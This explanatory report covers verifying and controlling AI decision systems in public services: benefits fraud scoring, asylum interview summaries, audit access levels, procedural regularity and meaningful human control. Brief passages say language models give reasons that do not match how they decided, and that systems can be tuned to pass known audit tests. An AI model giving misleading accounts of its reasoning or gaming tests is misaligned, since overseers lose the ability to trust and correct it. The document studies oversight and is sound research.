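# Verifiability and Human Control of AI Decisions in Government and Other High-Stakes Uses

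## How AI is used in decisions about people

Public bodies, hospitals, lenders and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. A benefits office may use a model to select claims for further review, and a bank may use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay. US federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the increase came about because NASA began listing research uses it had previously left out, and the total includes pilots and retired systems as well as those in daily operation. Agencies classed 12% of the uses as "high-impact", which requires them to follow minimum risk management practices.

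An AI decision system consists of an AI system and the people, data and procedures that turn its output into a decision about someone. The law divides responsibility for the AI system between two roles, defined in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A public authority can be either and is often both.

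### Rules, scores, language models and agents

The simplest systems apply rules that people wrote in advance. Finland's KEHA Centre, a state agency that supports the employment services, uses such software to issue the statements on which unemployment benefit depends. According to the agency's *Automated decision-making* (2024), the software uses no probabilistic reasoning or learning AI and handles only matters that need no case-by-case judgement. If a jobseeker who has the chance to comment submits a statement, the file goes to an official. The EU definition of an AI system depends on inference, so software like this is at the edge of the definition or outside it. It is still a useful baseline because anyone who has the rules and the facts can work out the result by hand. The drawback is that the rules do not fit every case and experts have to supply all of them, as Zuiderveen Borgesius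 noted of the expert systems of the 1980s in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018).

A statistical risk score comes from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses such a model to assess requests for advances, which are early payments for people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. According to the department's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was trained on the outcomes of earlier advances and estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score. The employee also does not know whether the model referred a request, because the department mixes in requests from a random control group.

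The control group also lets the department measure the model's effectiveness, which was around three times that of random selection in 2024/25. The record contains no hit rate for either group, so a reader cannot tell whether the model raised it from 3% to 9%, for example, or from 20% to 60%. The department built the model in-house, so it is both provider and deployer.

Language models are used to classify or summarise documents. The UK Home Office uses one to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers who used the tool in pilots spent an average of 23 minutes less on each transcript, a saving of 32%. Specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The tool went into operation in April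 2026. When asked in Parliament how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, the minister Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence and that the department regularly checks interviews and decisions. Norris did not mention checking each summary before caseworkers use it, which is how the faulty 9% were caught in the pilots.

Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* objects that a system that writes new text can leave out facts that matter to the claim. It also identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which makes the roles of provider and deployer harder to assign. OpenAI provides the general-purpose model, but under the AI Act, an office that builds a tool on it and puts the tool into service under its own name would be both the tool's provider and its deployer.

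AI agents produce text and also carry out tasks, working out the steps and using other software to complete them. In an early public example from Ukraine, a citizen can ask the Diia.AI assistant for an income certificate, and it has one issued to their account. The OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026) lists the certificate as the first such service and the assistant as still in open beta. Issuing a certificate takes little judgement, but the United Arab Emirates plans to use agents for work that takes more. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) describes a mandate to use agents in half of government sectors, services and operations by 2028, and the framework covers making decisions as well as carrying out tasks. One of the country's first four agents works on tax audits. The Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features*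 (2026) credits it with better data checks and faster reviews, but does not specify whether it can make the final decision on a tax bill.

### From a score to a decision

A model gives each case a risk score. The office chooses a cut-off, and the system flags every case above it for review, refusal or investigation. A human reviewer then looks at the file and accepts, changes or rejects the system's proposal. In a fully automated system, the flag triggers the outcome directly.

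The threshold is a policy choice, although it may look like a technical setting. If the office lowers it, the system catches more errors but also stops more people with valid claims. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how many cases the reviewers can handle, and the model has no information about either.

A threshold is also hard to interpret without knowing the procedure that produces the score. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested eight reasonable set-ups of GPT-4o on sorting 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. A rule that sent any output scoring below 0.99 to human review flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of all outputs, depending on the set-up, while accuracy barely changed. Some of that spread arose because the scores were read off crudely, in some set-ups before the model had reached its answer, so better-built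 scores may well vary less. But an office that copied the 0.99 threshold from another office's manual would not know how many outputs its staff would have to review.

An AI system's flag can affect a person before any reviewer decides the case. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a collection of examples for the AI Act, classifies a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk even though a human then handles the case, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. The delay can be short. The Department for Work and Pensions reports that the median wait for advances that the UK model flagged and an official then approved was one day longer than for automatic approvals. Half of the people whose advances were flagged and then approved waited longer than that median, and they had asked for an advance because they needed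 money before their first payment.

### How much the system decides

Finnish law clearly defines full automation as issuing the decision that closes a case without a natural person having reviewed and approved it. Decision support is a much broader category, in which a person decides with the help of a score, a summary or a recommendation. People disagree about where decision support ends, partly because legal duties depend on it.

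US federal rules treat a use of AI as high-impact if the output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision. The US Office of Personnel Management says in *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process* that an output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the test was "extremely narrow", and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler proposed asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The New Zealand Law Commission starts its review with a similarly broad definition, counting any digital technology that assists a decision (*Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government*, 2026).

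The European Commission classes a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular applicant as high-risk. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for the same handler from the high-risk rules, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Like the American exemption, this one rests on an assumption about what a busy person will do. Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that people who lack the time, context or skills to judge a case may "rubber stamp" what the computer prepared. Where they do, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person signs it.

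Some AI systems affect people without deciding individual cases. Governments use AI to sort consultation responses, find research and track public complaints, and the results shape policy. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups matched the human coders' labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different set-ups. The five largest topics were the same in every set-up, but the top two swapped places in three of them. If a ministry reallocated money based on that ranking, the people affected would get no decision letter and so would have nothing to appeal.

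### High stakes and the duties of the state

A use is high-stakes when a wrong decision does someone serious harm that they can do little to avoid or undo. The AI Act's *Recital 58* treats decisions about benefits as high-risk because claimants typically depend on the payments and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority. It also treats credit scoring as high-risk, because a score can determine whether a person gets housing, electricity or a telephone contract. The US list, as ML Strategies summarises it, covers civil rights, privacy, education, housing, insurance, credit, employment, and health and safety. In policing and migration, a mistaken flag can lead to arrest, detention or return to a dangerous country. In medicine an error can delay treatment, and with weapons it can kill.

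Private firms also make high-stakes decisions, and lenders must obey discrimination and data protection law. But a lender is largely free to choose its customers, and an applicant it refuses can try another bank. A benefits claimant can go to only one office, and that office exercises public power. It therefore owes the claimant more: a legal basis for its actions, reasons for its decision, the same treatment as others in the same position, and a way to appeal.

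The Finnish system illustrates what meeting these duties involves. The KEHA Centre traces its processing rules to named statutes or settled practice, tells jobseekers in advance that software may resolve their case, labels each automated result as such, and can show for at least five years which rules decided it. Finnish law allows an automated decision against someone only if that person can seek full redress, and at the transport agency Traficom a human official handles every request for review. All of this is easier when a system applies written rules than when it produces a risk score. A risk score is based on correlations, and the fact that similar claims have often been wrong is not a legal ground for refusing a claim, so the reviewer has to find a ground in the file.

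In England and Wales, the law has yet to settle how existing duties apply to automated decisions by the state. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) notes that public law there developed to hold human officials to account, and that no specific framework governs these decisions. It is unclear even whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a given statutory function.

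### A benefits office in numbers

A hypothetical benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month, 500 of which contain an error. A model scores every claim, and the office flags the 1,000 that meet its threshold. Of the flagged claims, 300 contain an error and 700 do not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim contains an error | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Claim is correct | 700 | 8,800 | 9,500 |
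| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Three rates describe the model's performance:

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 300 / 1,000 = 30%.
- The detection rate is the share of erroneous claims that the model flags: 300 / 500 = 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags anyway: 700 / 9,500, or about 7.4%.

The office could correctly say that it leaves more than 92% of correct claims alone, and a critic could correctly reply that seven flags in ten are wrong. Both statements are about the same 700 people, whose correct claims were flagged. The percentages differ so much because faulty claims are rare, so a small share of the 9,500 correct claims outnumbers a large share of the 500 faulty ones. Overall accuracy is even less helpful. The model classifies 9,100 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 91%, whereas a model that never flagged anything would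 score 95%.

A precision of 30% is six times what the office would get by drawing claims at random. It is also broadly in line with practice. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that 20% of the claims that officials examined in a large British review programme in 2024-25 were incorrect. A real office would learn about the 300 and the 700 in the table by reviewing those claims, but it would discover the 200 missed errors only if it also checked a sample of the claims that the model had passed.

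Four reviewers check the flags, with 600 working hours between them each month. That gives them 36 minutes per flag, including the time to write up the result. If the office lowered the threshold until it had 2,000 flags, they would have 18 minutes for each. By comparison, the Home Office figures imply that a caseworker without the summarising tool spent about 70 minutes on an asylum transcript alone. Staff numbers can also fall without a drop in flags. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

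The office tells one of the 700 claimants that it is holding a payment while it looks into the claim. The claimant cannot see the score, the threshold or the data, and has only the office's word that it applied the same model and threshold to everybody. The reviewer has 36 minutes for the file, may not notice that the flag is wrong, and may have no say over a model that makes the same mistake in hundreds of other claims. This raises the questions of who can check what the office says and who can correct the mistake.

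## What it means for a decision system to be verifiable

The benefits office says that it applied the same model and threshold to everybody. A claim like this is verifiable if someone who does not trust the office can check it with the access they have. Verifiability therefore depends on the claim, who is checking it, what they can access and what standard of proof applies. An auditor with a right to see the office's database could compare the month's 10,000 scores with its 1,000 flags, but the claimant, who has only one letter, cannot check the claim. Calling a whole system "verifiable" means little without specifying which claims can be checked and by whom.

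*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) similarly asks how far AI developers make claims that others can assess, and adds that making such claims is only part of being trustworthy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the two sides the Prover and the Verifier, and splits the claim of compliance with a treaty into smaller claims that together imply it. The office's claim can also be split into smaller claims, any one of which could be false while the rest are true: the same model version ran all month, the threshold never changed, the model received the data that claimants had supplied, and every score above the threshold led to a flag.

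How much proof a checker needs depends on what they want to rule out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system and take the company's statements largely at face value, so they can find mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception. At the highest, several independent teams make unannounced inspections and take hardware apart to look for tampering. The paper describes this level as infeasible today. Similarly, an auditor at a benefits office who reads a hundred files that the office selected may well notice carelessness, but is unlikely to notice fraud.

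### Transparency, explanation, accuracy and records

Four other properties are easy to confuse with verifiability, and a system can have any of them without it.

Publishing the office's source code and threshold provides transparency, but the claimant still cannot tell whether the office ran that code on their file. The office can also keep its rule secret and use cryptography to prove that it applied the same rule to everybody.

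An explanation can be clear and wrong. The letter might say that the office flagged the claim because the rent had risen sharply, when something else produced the score. This is a particular problem with language models, because the reasons they give for a decision tend not to match how they reached it, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor can also verify a score that nobody can explain, by rerunning a model with a million parameters on the same file and getting exactly the score that the office reported.

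The office's model classifies 91% of claims correctly, whether or not outsiders can confirm the figure. Conversely, an auditor who rechecked all 1,000 flagged claims could verify that most of the flags are wrong.

Traceability means that someone can follow a decision back through the records to the data, the software version and the people involved. But *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that a log is an ordinary computer file, which people can rewrite to show events that never happened. Some statements about a system can also be checked without records. For example, a tester can submit two invented claims that differ only in the claimant's name and see whether the system scores them alike today, even if the office has never kept a log.

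### Why publishing the code is not enough

*Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to make automated decisions accountable. This contradicted the dominant view among legal scholars at the time, that transparency would make these decisions accountable.

Publishing a system's code is not enough to make it verifiable, because people are bad at predicting what a program will do by reading it. The Heartbleed security flaw, a common type of programming error, sat for two years in code that anyone could inspect, and the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it. Reading the code of a machine learning system reveals even less, because the code shows how the system learns from data, not the rule it learned. The same line of code can also do different things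 depending on the other software installed on the machine. Some systems update themselves after every decision, so a published version is out of date before anyone has analysed it. Even a person who understands the published rule perfectly may still wonder whether an official followed it in their case or singled them out.

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is unnecessary because an office can prove particular facts about a secret rule, for instance that it ignores gender, without revealing the rest. Offices have good reasons for secrecy. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, tax cheats would avoid them. Files also contain medical and financial details that the law may forbid an office to release.

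### What reading and testing can show

Reviewers can examine a program by reading it, which computer scientists call static analysis, or by running it, which they call dynamic testing.

A static review can establish what data a program takes in, what kind of output it produces and where it treats cases differently, such as those above and below an income limit. For some programs it can also establish an invariant, a fact that holds for every input. It does not show how the running program interacts with its surroundings.

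Dynamic testing shows what the program does, but only for the inputs someone tries. A form with 60 yes-or-no questions has over a quintillion (2^60) possible sets of answers. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than 36,000 years. An untested set of answers may get a different result from a tested one, even if the two differ only slightly.

The two methods work better together. If the code shows that the program treats all rents above a certain limit identically, one test covers all of them. Kroll and colleagues add, relying on two theorems, that no such combination will work for every program.

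In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose such a program, a "decider", existed. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the decider to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction. Therefore no decider can exist.

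In 1953, H. G. Rice extended the result to every nontrivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. One such property is flagging at least one claim. For any program P and input x, one can write a new program that first runs P on x and, if P ever finishes, flags whatever claim it has received. The new program flags claims if and only if P stops on x. A general test for flagging at least one claim would therefore also solve Turing's problem, which no program can do.

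These theorems apply to methods that must work for all programs. Engineers can still prove properties of particular programs, and they have done so for an entire operating system. A typical risk model always stops, and a form with a fixed set of possible answers has finitely many inputs, so the obstacle is the 36,000 years and not undecidability. Kroll and colleagues claim more than the theorems support when they write that observers can "never be certain" of a property unless the system's design guarantees it, but their practical advice does not depend on this claim.

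That advice is to design systems to produce evidence from the start. Regulators approved one radiation therapy machine based on its manufacturer's claims, and a subtle software bug led to six accidents and three deaths. For decisions about people, the evidence includes the rule in force, the inputs and the result for each case, in a form that the office cannot later change without detection. If the benefits office does not record which model version scored a claim in March, an auditor in June may be unable to find out.

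### Procedural regularity

An office has procedural regularity if it decides every case under the same rule and fixed that rule in advance. Kroll and colleagues derive the idea from the American principle of due process, under which rules must be general and not aimed at an individual. They break it down into conditions that a computer system can be built to meet:

- The office used the same rule for every decision.
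- It fixed the whole rule, and reliably recorded it, before it knew whose cases it would decide.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random numbers that the rule uses.

Suppose the office raises its threshold on the 20th of the month because the reviewers have fallen behind. It may flag a claimant on the 5th but not another with the same score on the 25th. Even if the reason is sensible, this breaks procedural regularity unless the rule fixed in advance also specified how the threshold changes with the backlog.

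None of this requires the rule to be public. Before the first decision, an office could publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the rule without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. It could then use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it, to demonstrate that each result came from that rule. This works for the flag but not for the human review, because nobody can rerun the reviewer's 36 minutes with a file. For that part of the decision, a claimant depends on written reasons and an appeal.

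### What each level of access can settle

Auditors call access to outputs alone "black-box" access: they can submit inputs and see the results. "White-box" access means full access to the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Grey-box access, in between, gives a limited view of the inside. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to the training data, documents, code and internal test results, which an auditor can have alongside any of the others. Applied to the benefits office, the main levels settle different claims:

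| Access | A claim it can settle | A claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | These two test claims, identical except for the postcode, receive different scores. | No two such claims ever receive different scores. |
| Outputs with data and documents | Reviewers found an error in 300 of the 1,000 flagged claims. | The model has no hidden behaviour that the records fail to show. |
| Full access to the model | The model has no input for nationality. | The office used this model, and no other, in March. |

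An auditor who sees only the model's outputs cannot calculate its precision, because the outputs do not show which flagged claims contain an error. An auditor with full access to the model but no documents could study every weight and still not know who chose the threshold or why.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also treat time as part of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They report that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their proposed access levels are for the most advanced general-purpose models. Full access is far easier to arrange for a simple scoring model with forty weights, which fit on a sheet of paper. It is harder for an office that builds a tool on another company's language model, because the office may have only black-box access to that model and cannot give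 an auditor any more access than that.

### Is access to outputs enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a system and observing its outputs. An auditor cannot try every input and has to guess which ones matter, so rare failures and deliberately hidden behaviour are easy to miss. The auditor also cannot examine parts of the system separately to find out, for example, whether a model is safe in itself or only has a good filter in front of it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When an auditor does find a problem, the outputs give little indication of its cause.

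With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a mistake, instead of finding them by trial and error. Researchers have developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models by working them out on an open model first. An auditor can also look for information inside the model. Finding no trace of a user's political views in its internal state is better evidence that the model does not tailor answers to those views than any number of sample conversations.

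The case for better attacks is stronger than the case for interpreting a model's internal state. Casper and colleagues concede that interpretation methods are imperfect and that thoroughly analyzing large models is an unsolved problem. *Position* (2026) similarly concludes that governments presume a verification apparatus "that exists only partially".

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access yields concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also considers the results guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the same system, with the same settings, that the office uses for real claims. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than that, so it is compatible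 with much of what Casper and colleagues say.

Developers object to deeper access mainly because of secrecy and security. Auditors could leak a model or trade secrets, and those who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who see how a model's safety filters work learn how to get around them, and that supervising outsiders takes up staff time. Google told the European Union in 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Kroll and colleagues also see little value in reading source code, but an auditor with white-box access examines the trained model, which contains the rule the system learned.

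Other industries have dealt with similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. An AI auditor can run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Some of the technical safeguards are still slow or cumbersome. But the objections are weaker in a public office than they first appear. The risk that claimants will game the rule is a reason to keep it from the public, but not from a sworn auditor.

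### Hard cases

**The published code may not be the code that runs.** A US federal commission tests and certifies voting software, and many jurisdictions require certification before use. Kroll and colleagues report that in many cases uncertified updates still replaced the certified versions, because of pressure to add functions or fix bugs. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a less visible variant called "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but the settings around it change. An auditor can rerun old cases through the published code and compare the results with the decisions people received. A mismatch proves that something other than the published code was involved, but a match is evidence only for the cases tried, and only if the office's records are genuine. Secure hardware can provide stronger evidence. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025)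 built a prototype that lets users confirm that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested, provided they trust the hardware's maker.

The US Diversity Visa Lottery, as Kroll and colleagues described it in 2017, chose applicants at random for 50,000 visas a year. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and winners risked reprisals at home from people who took a visa as proof of secret work for the United States. Publishing the software would not have shown that the draw was fair, because the software apparently drew new random numbers on every run and nobody could reproduce the result. An official could have run it repeatedly until a favoured applicant won, and nobody could have detected this from the final list.

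Kroll and colleagues propose calculating all the random numbers from one recorded starting value, the seed. The department would commit to its software and the list of applicants in advance, and the seed would be chosen in a way the department could not control, for example partly at a public ceremony. An authorised reviewer could then repeat the draw exactly. It would still be hard to prove that the list contained no invented applicants whose winning places officials could give away later. The British benefits department's random control group raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because someone whose request goes to an official "at random" cannot check that the selection was random.

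A proof that software matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful. An office could prove that it treated all 10,000 claims alike and still have treated all of them unlawfully. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly used an unlawful method to calculate the debts of large numbers of welfare recipients. Procedural regularity still has some value, because if the office can prove which rule it applied to everyone, a court that finds the rule unlawful also knows whose decisions are affected.

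Often nobody can settle in advance whether a rule is lawful. Legislators leave laws vague because they cannot agree or cannot foresee every case, and courts fill in the details later. A programmer has to choose one reading, which the software then applies to everyone. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise computer scientists to build systems that a court can review afterwards, rather than expect a complete specification from the legislature.

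**A claim that a system is fair cannot be verified until the parties agree on what "fair" means.** The office using the system may mean that its model does not use nationality. A claimants' group may reply that the office flags correct claims from immigrants more often than other correct claims. Both statements could be true, and both can be verified, the first with access to the model and the second with data on outcomes by nationality. But no amount of access will make the parties agree on a definition. The two kinds of fairness can even conflict, because a model sometimes treats groups more equally when it is allowed to take group membership into account.

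American law gives organisations a reason to consider fairness when they design a decision system. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city but did not object to employers designing a test from the start to give everyone a fair opportunity. Kroll and colleagues infer that an agency that finds unequal results only in a later audit may face legal difficulties if it tries to correct them.

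## What it means for people to control a decision system

An auditor can establish that seven in ten of the benefits office's flags are wrong, but cannot change the model or the threshold. Someone else must have the power to do that and understand the system well enough to use that power sensibly. This is usually called meaningful human control.

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), and a year later it was a central theme of United Nations talks. Critics of these weapons feared that machines could not tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Some held that a machine should never decide who dies, however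 well it performs, and many worried that nobody would be responsible if an attack was a war crime. The term covered all of these concerns and won wide support, but states never agreed on a definition, and the United States criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave an influential definition of human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argued that people need the same kind of control wherever technology puts lives, freedom or privacy at risk, and used self-driving cars as their civilian example. Researchers have since applied the idea to surgical robots, diagnostic software and smart homes (Kozlovski, 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*).

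### Why being in the loop is not enough

Engineers describe people as in, on or out of a system's "loop", the cycle in which it takes in information and acts. A person in the loop must act before each decision takes effect. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. When people are out of the loop, nobody can step in while the system is running. One office can have people in several of these positions at once. For example, the benefits office's reviewers are in the loop for the 1,000 flagged claims and out of it for the 9,000 that the model passes.

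Terms such as "in the loop" describe a person's role in a decision process, but not how much control that role gives them. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that such a person may lack the information or options to influence the outcome, or may misjudge what the system can do.

A veto also falls short of control because it applies to one file at a time and does not change the model or the threshold. Reviewers never see the 200 faulty claims that the model misses, so they cannot veto the model's decisions on those claims.

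Legal accountability can also exist without control. Under strict liability, an office might have to compensate every claimant it treated wrongly, even if nobody there could have prevented the mistake. But criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act otherwise. A law that simply names a responsible official may therefore be unfair to that official, and a court may be unable to enforce it.

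### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who knows they ought to help a stranger in danger outside, but cannot leave the house, does not meet the first requirement. A brainwashed person does not meet the second, because the reasons they respond to are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to decisions people make through machines, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

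The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This means that the system would behave differently if the relevant reasons or facts were different. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it tracked the snow in the background rather than the animals, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

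A benefits model could fail in the same way. Suppose it has learned that claims submitted late at night often contain errors. It then flags a nurse who files a correct claim after a late shift and misses a careless claimant who files at noon. A system can meet the tracking condition and still make some mistakes, because the condition allows for probabilistic systems and leaves people to decide how much reliability a given use needs. But the condition also includes the word "verifiably", so a system that responds to the right reasons still fails it if nobody can show that it does.

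The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally, for instance with blame, because of what the system does.

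The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its decisions. Suppose the model's developer knows that only 30% of its flags are right but considers the decisions the office's responsibility. The head of the office accepts that responsibility but believes the flags are nearly always right. The condition fails even though both are acting in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version, in which programmers know a weapon's limits and commanders overestimate it. They want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who was at fault afterwards.

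### Whose reasons count

The relevant reasons can be those of designers, policymakers or legislators as well as the operator's, so the system does not always have to follow the operator. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later ordered reasons by how close they are to the action. A driver's wish to overtake now is a proximal reason, while the plan to get home safely and the purpose of the traffic laws are distal ones. As a simple rule, they suggested that a system should follow a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, as Kozlovski retells it, a car lets its driver take the wheel but takes control back when she fails to slow down for an obstacle.

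In the benefits office, a reviewer's wish to clear today's files is proximal, and the legislature's aim of paying people what they are entitled to is distal. Under this rule, the system may help the reviewer work faster as long as entitled people still get their money.

Scholars disagree about how far away a person can be and still have control. Some scholars of autonomous weapons argue that an operator must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that a commander already has control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures and use a weapon only where it will behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough for the procedures to guarantee control.

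What counts as a reason also matters. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that systems should track normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates someone. Kozlovski objects with the case of a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. Public offices have an easier starting point than carmakers because statutes state the purposes of a benefit, though often vaguely.

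### The responsibility gap

Much of the interest in control comes from an argument that AI systems can cause harm for which nobody is responsible:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and control what caused it.
2. Some AI systems cause harms that nobody could foresee or control.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harms that AI systems cause.
4. It is wrong to use a system for high-stakes decisions if nobody will be responsible for the harm it causes.
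5. Therefore, it is wrong to use such systems for high-stakes decisions.

**Does responsibility require foresight and control?** *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being blameworthy from being answerable, which means owing others an explanation. It argues that people whose role includes guarding against a type of harm are answerable when it occurs, even if they did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker defends a stricter view, that people can answer only for reasons they had a chance to respond to in the situation. Baum and colleagues reply that people already respond to those reasons when they take precautions beforehand. Their reply seems right about who owes an explanation, but it does not extend to who should be punished, and they leave open who must pay compensation.

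**Are there harms that nobody could foresee or control?** A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, one can often trace an AI system's mistake to whoever decided to buy or use it. Defenders of the argument respond with cases in which that earlier decision was reasonable too. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has no reason to suspect it. According to Kozlovski, Herbert is not to blame, cannot explain the recommendation, and has not shown himself to be prejudiced.

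But this clears only Herbert of blame. The provider may have tested the system carelessly, or the accrediting body may have missed an obvious bias. A gap remains only if both also took reasonable care, or if the necessary knowledge was split between people who each relied on the others. Such cases are possible, but probably rarer than the argument implies.

**Is it wrong to use a system if nobody will be responsible?** People accept some harms for which nobody is to blame, such as the unforeseeable side effects of a medicine. Baum and colleagues therefore prefer the term "control gap", which developers close by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, whether or not there is someone to blame. This is not quite enough for a public office. Even if errors are rare, the state owes a wrongly refused claimant the reasons for the decision and a way to correct it. This supports requiring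 someone to answer for each decision, which is a weaker demand than requiring someone to blame.

Baum and colleagues argue that when several parties are responsible, each is fully responsible, because responsibility is not divided among them. The office may still refer a claimant to the software company, and the company may refer them back.

### Can anyone measure control?

A common objection is that tracking and tracing are too vague to test. Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves open what it means to "understand" a system, so that designers can adapt it to different uses. Knowing how a system usually behaves might be enough, or the person might need expert knowledge of its inner workings. Ratti (2026) observes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that it is also unclear whether control is all-or-nothing. *Realising Meaningful Human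 Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which makes it easier to compare two designs but does not establish how much tracking is enough.

Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons often do not settle what to do. If two patients need the same organ, there may be good reasons for choosing either, and no calculation will show that one choice is better. Two systems could respond to all the relevant reasons and still pick different patients, so an observer cannot tell from the choice whether the tracking condition holds. The doctor also cannot fully justify the recommendation without knowing how the system made the trade-off. This problem affects benefits offices less, because there is usually a right answer about whether a claim contains an error, though often not about which errors to investigate first.

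Researchers have tried to make the conditions for human control measurable by breaking them into four properties. First, people define the situations in which it is morally acceptable for the system to operate, and they keep it within those situations. Second, people and the system have compatible representations of the situation and of each other. Third, people have the ability and authority to control the outcome. Fourth, each action is linked to someone who is aware of their responsibility.

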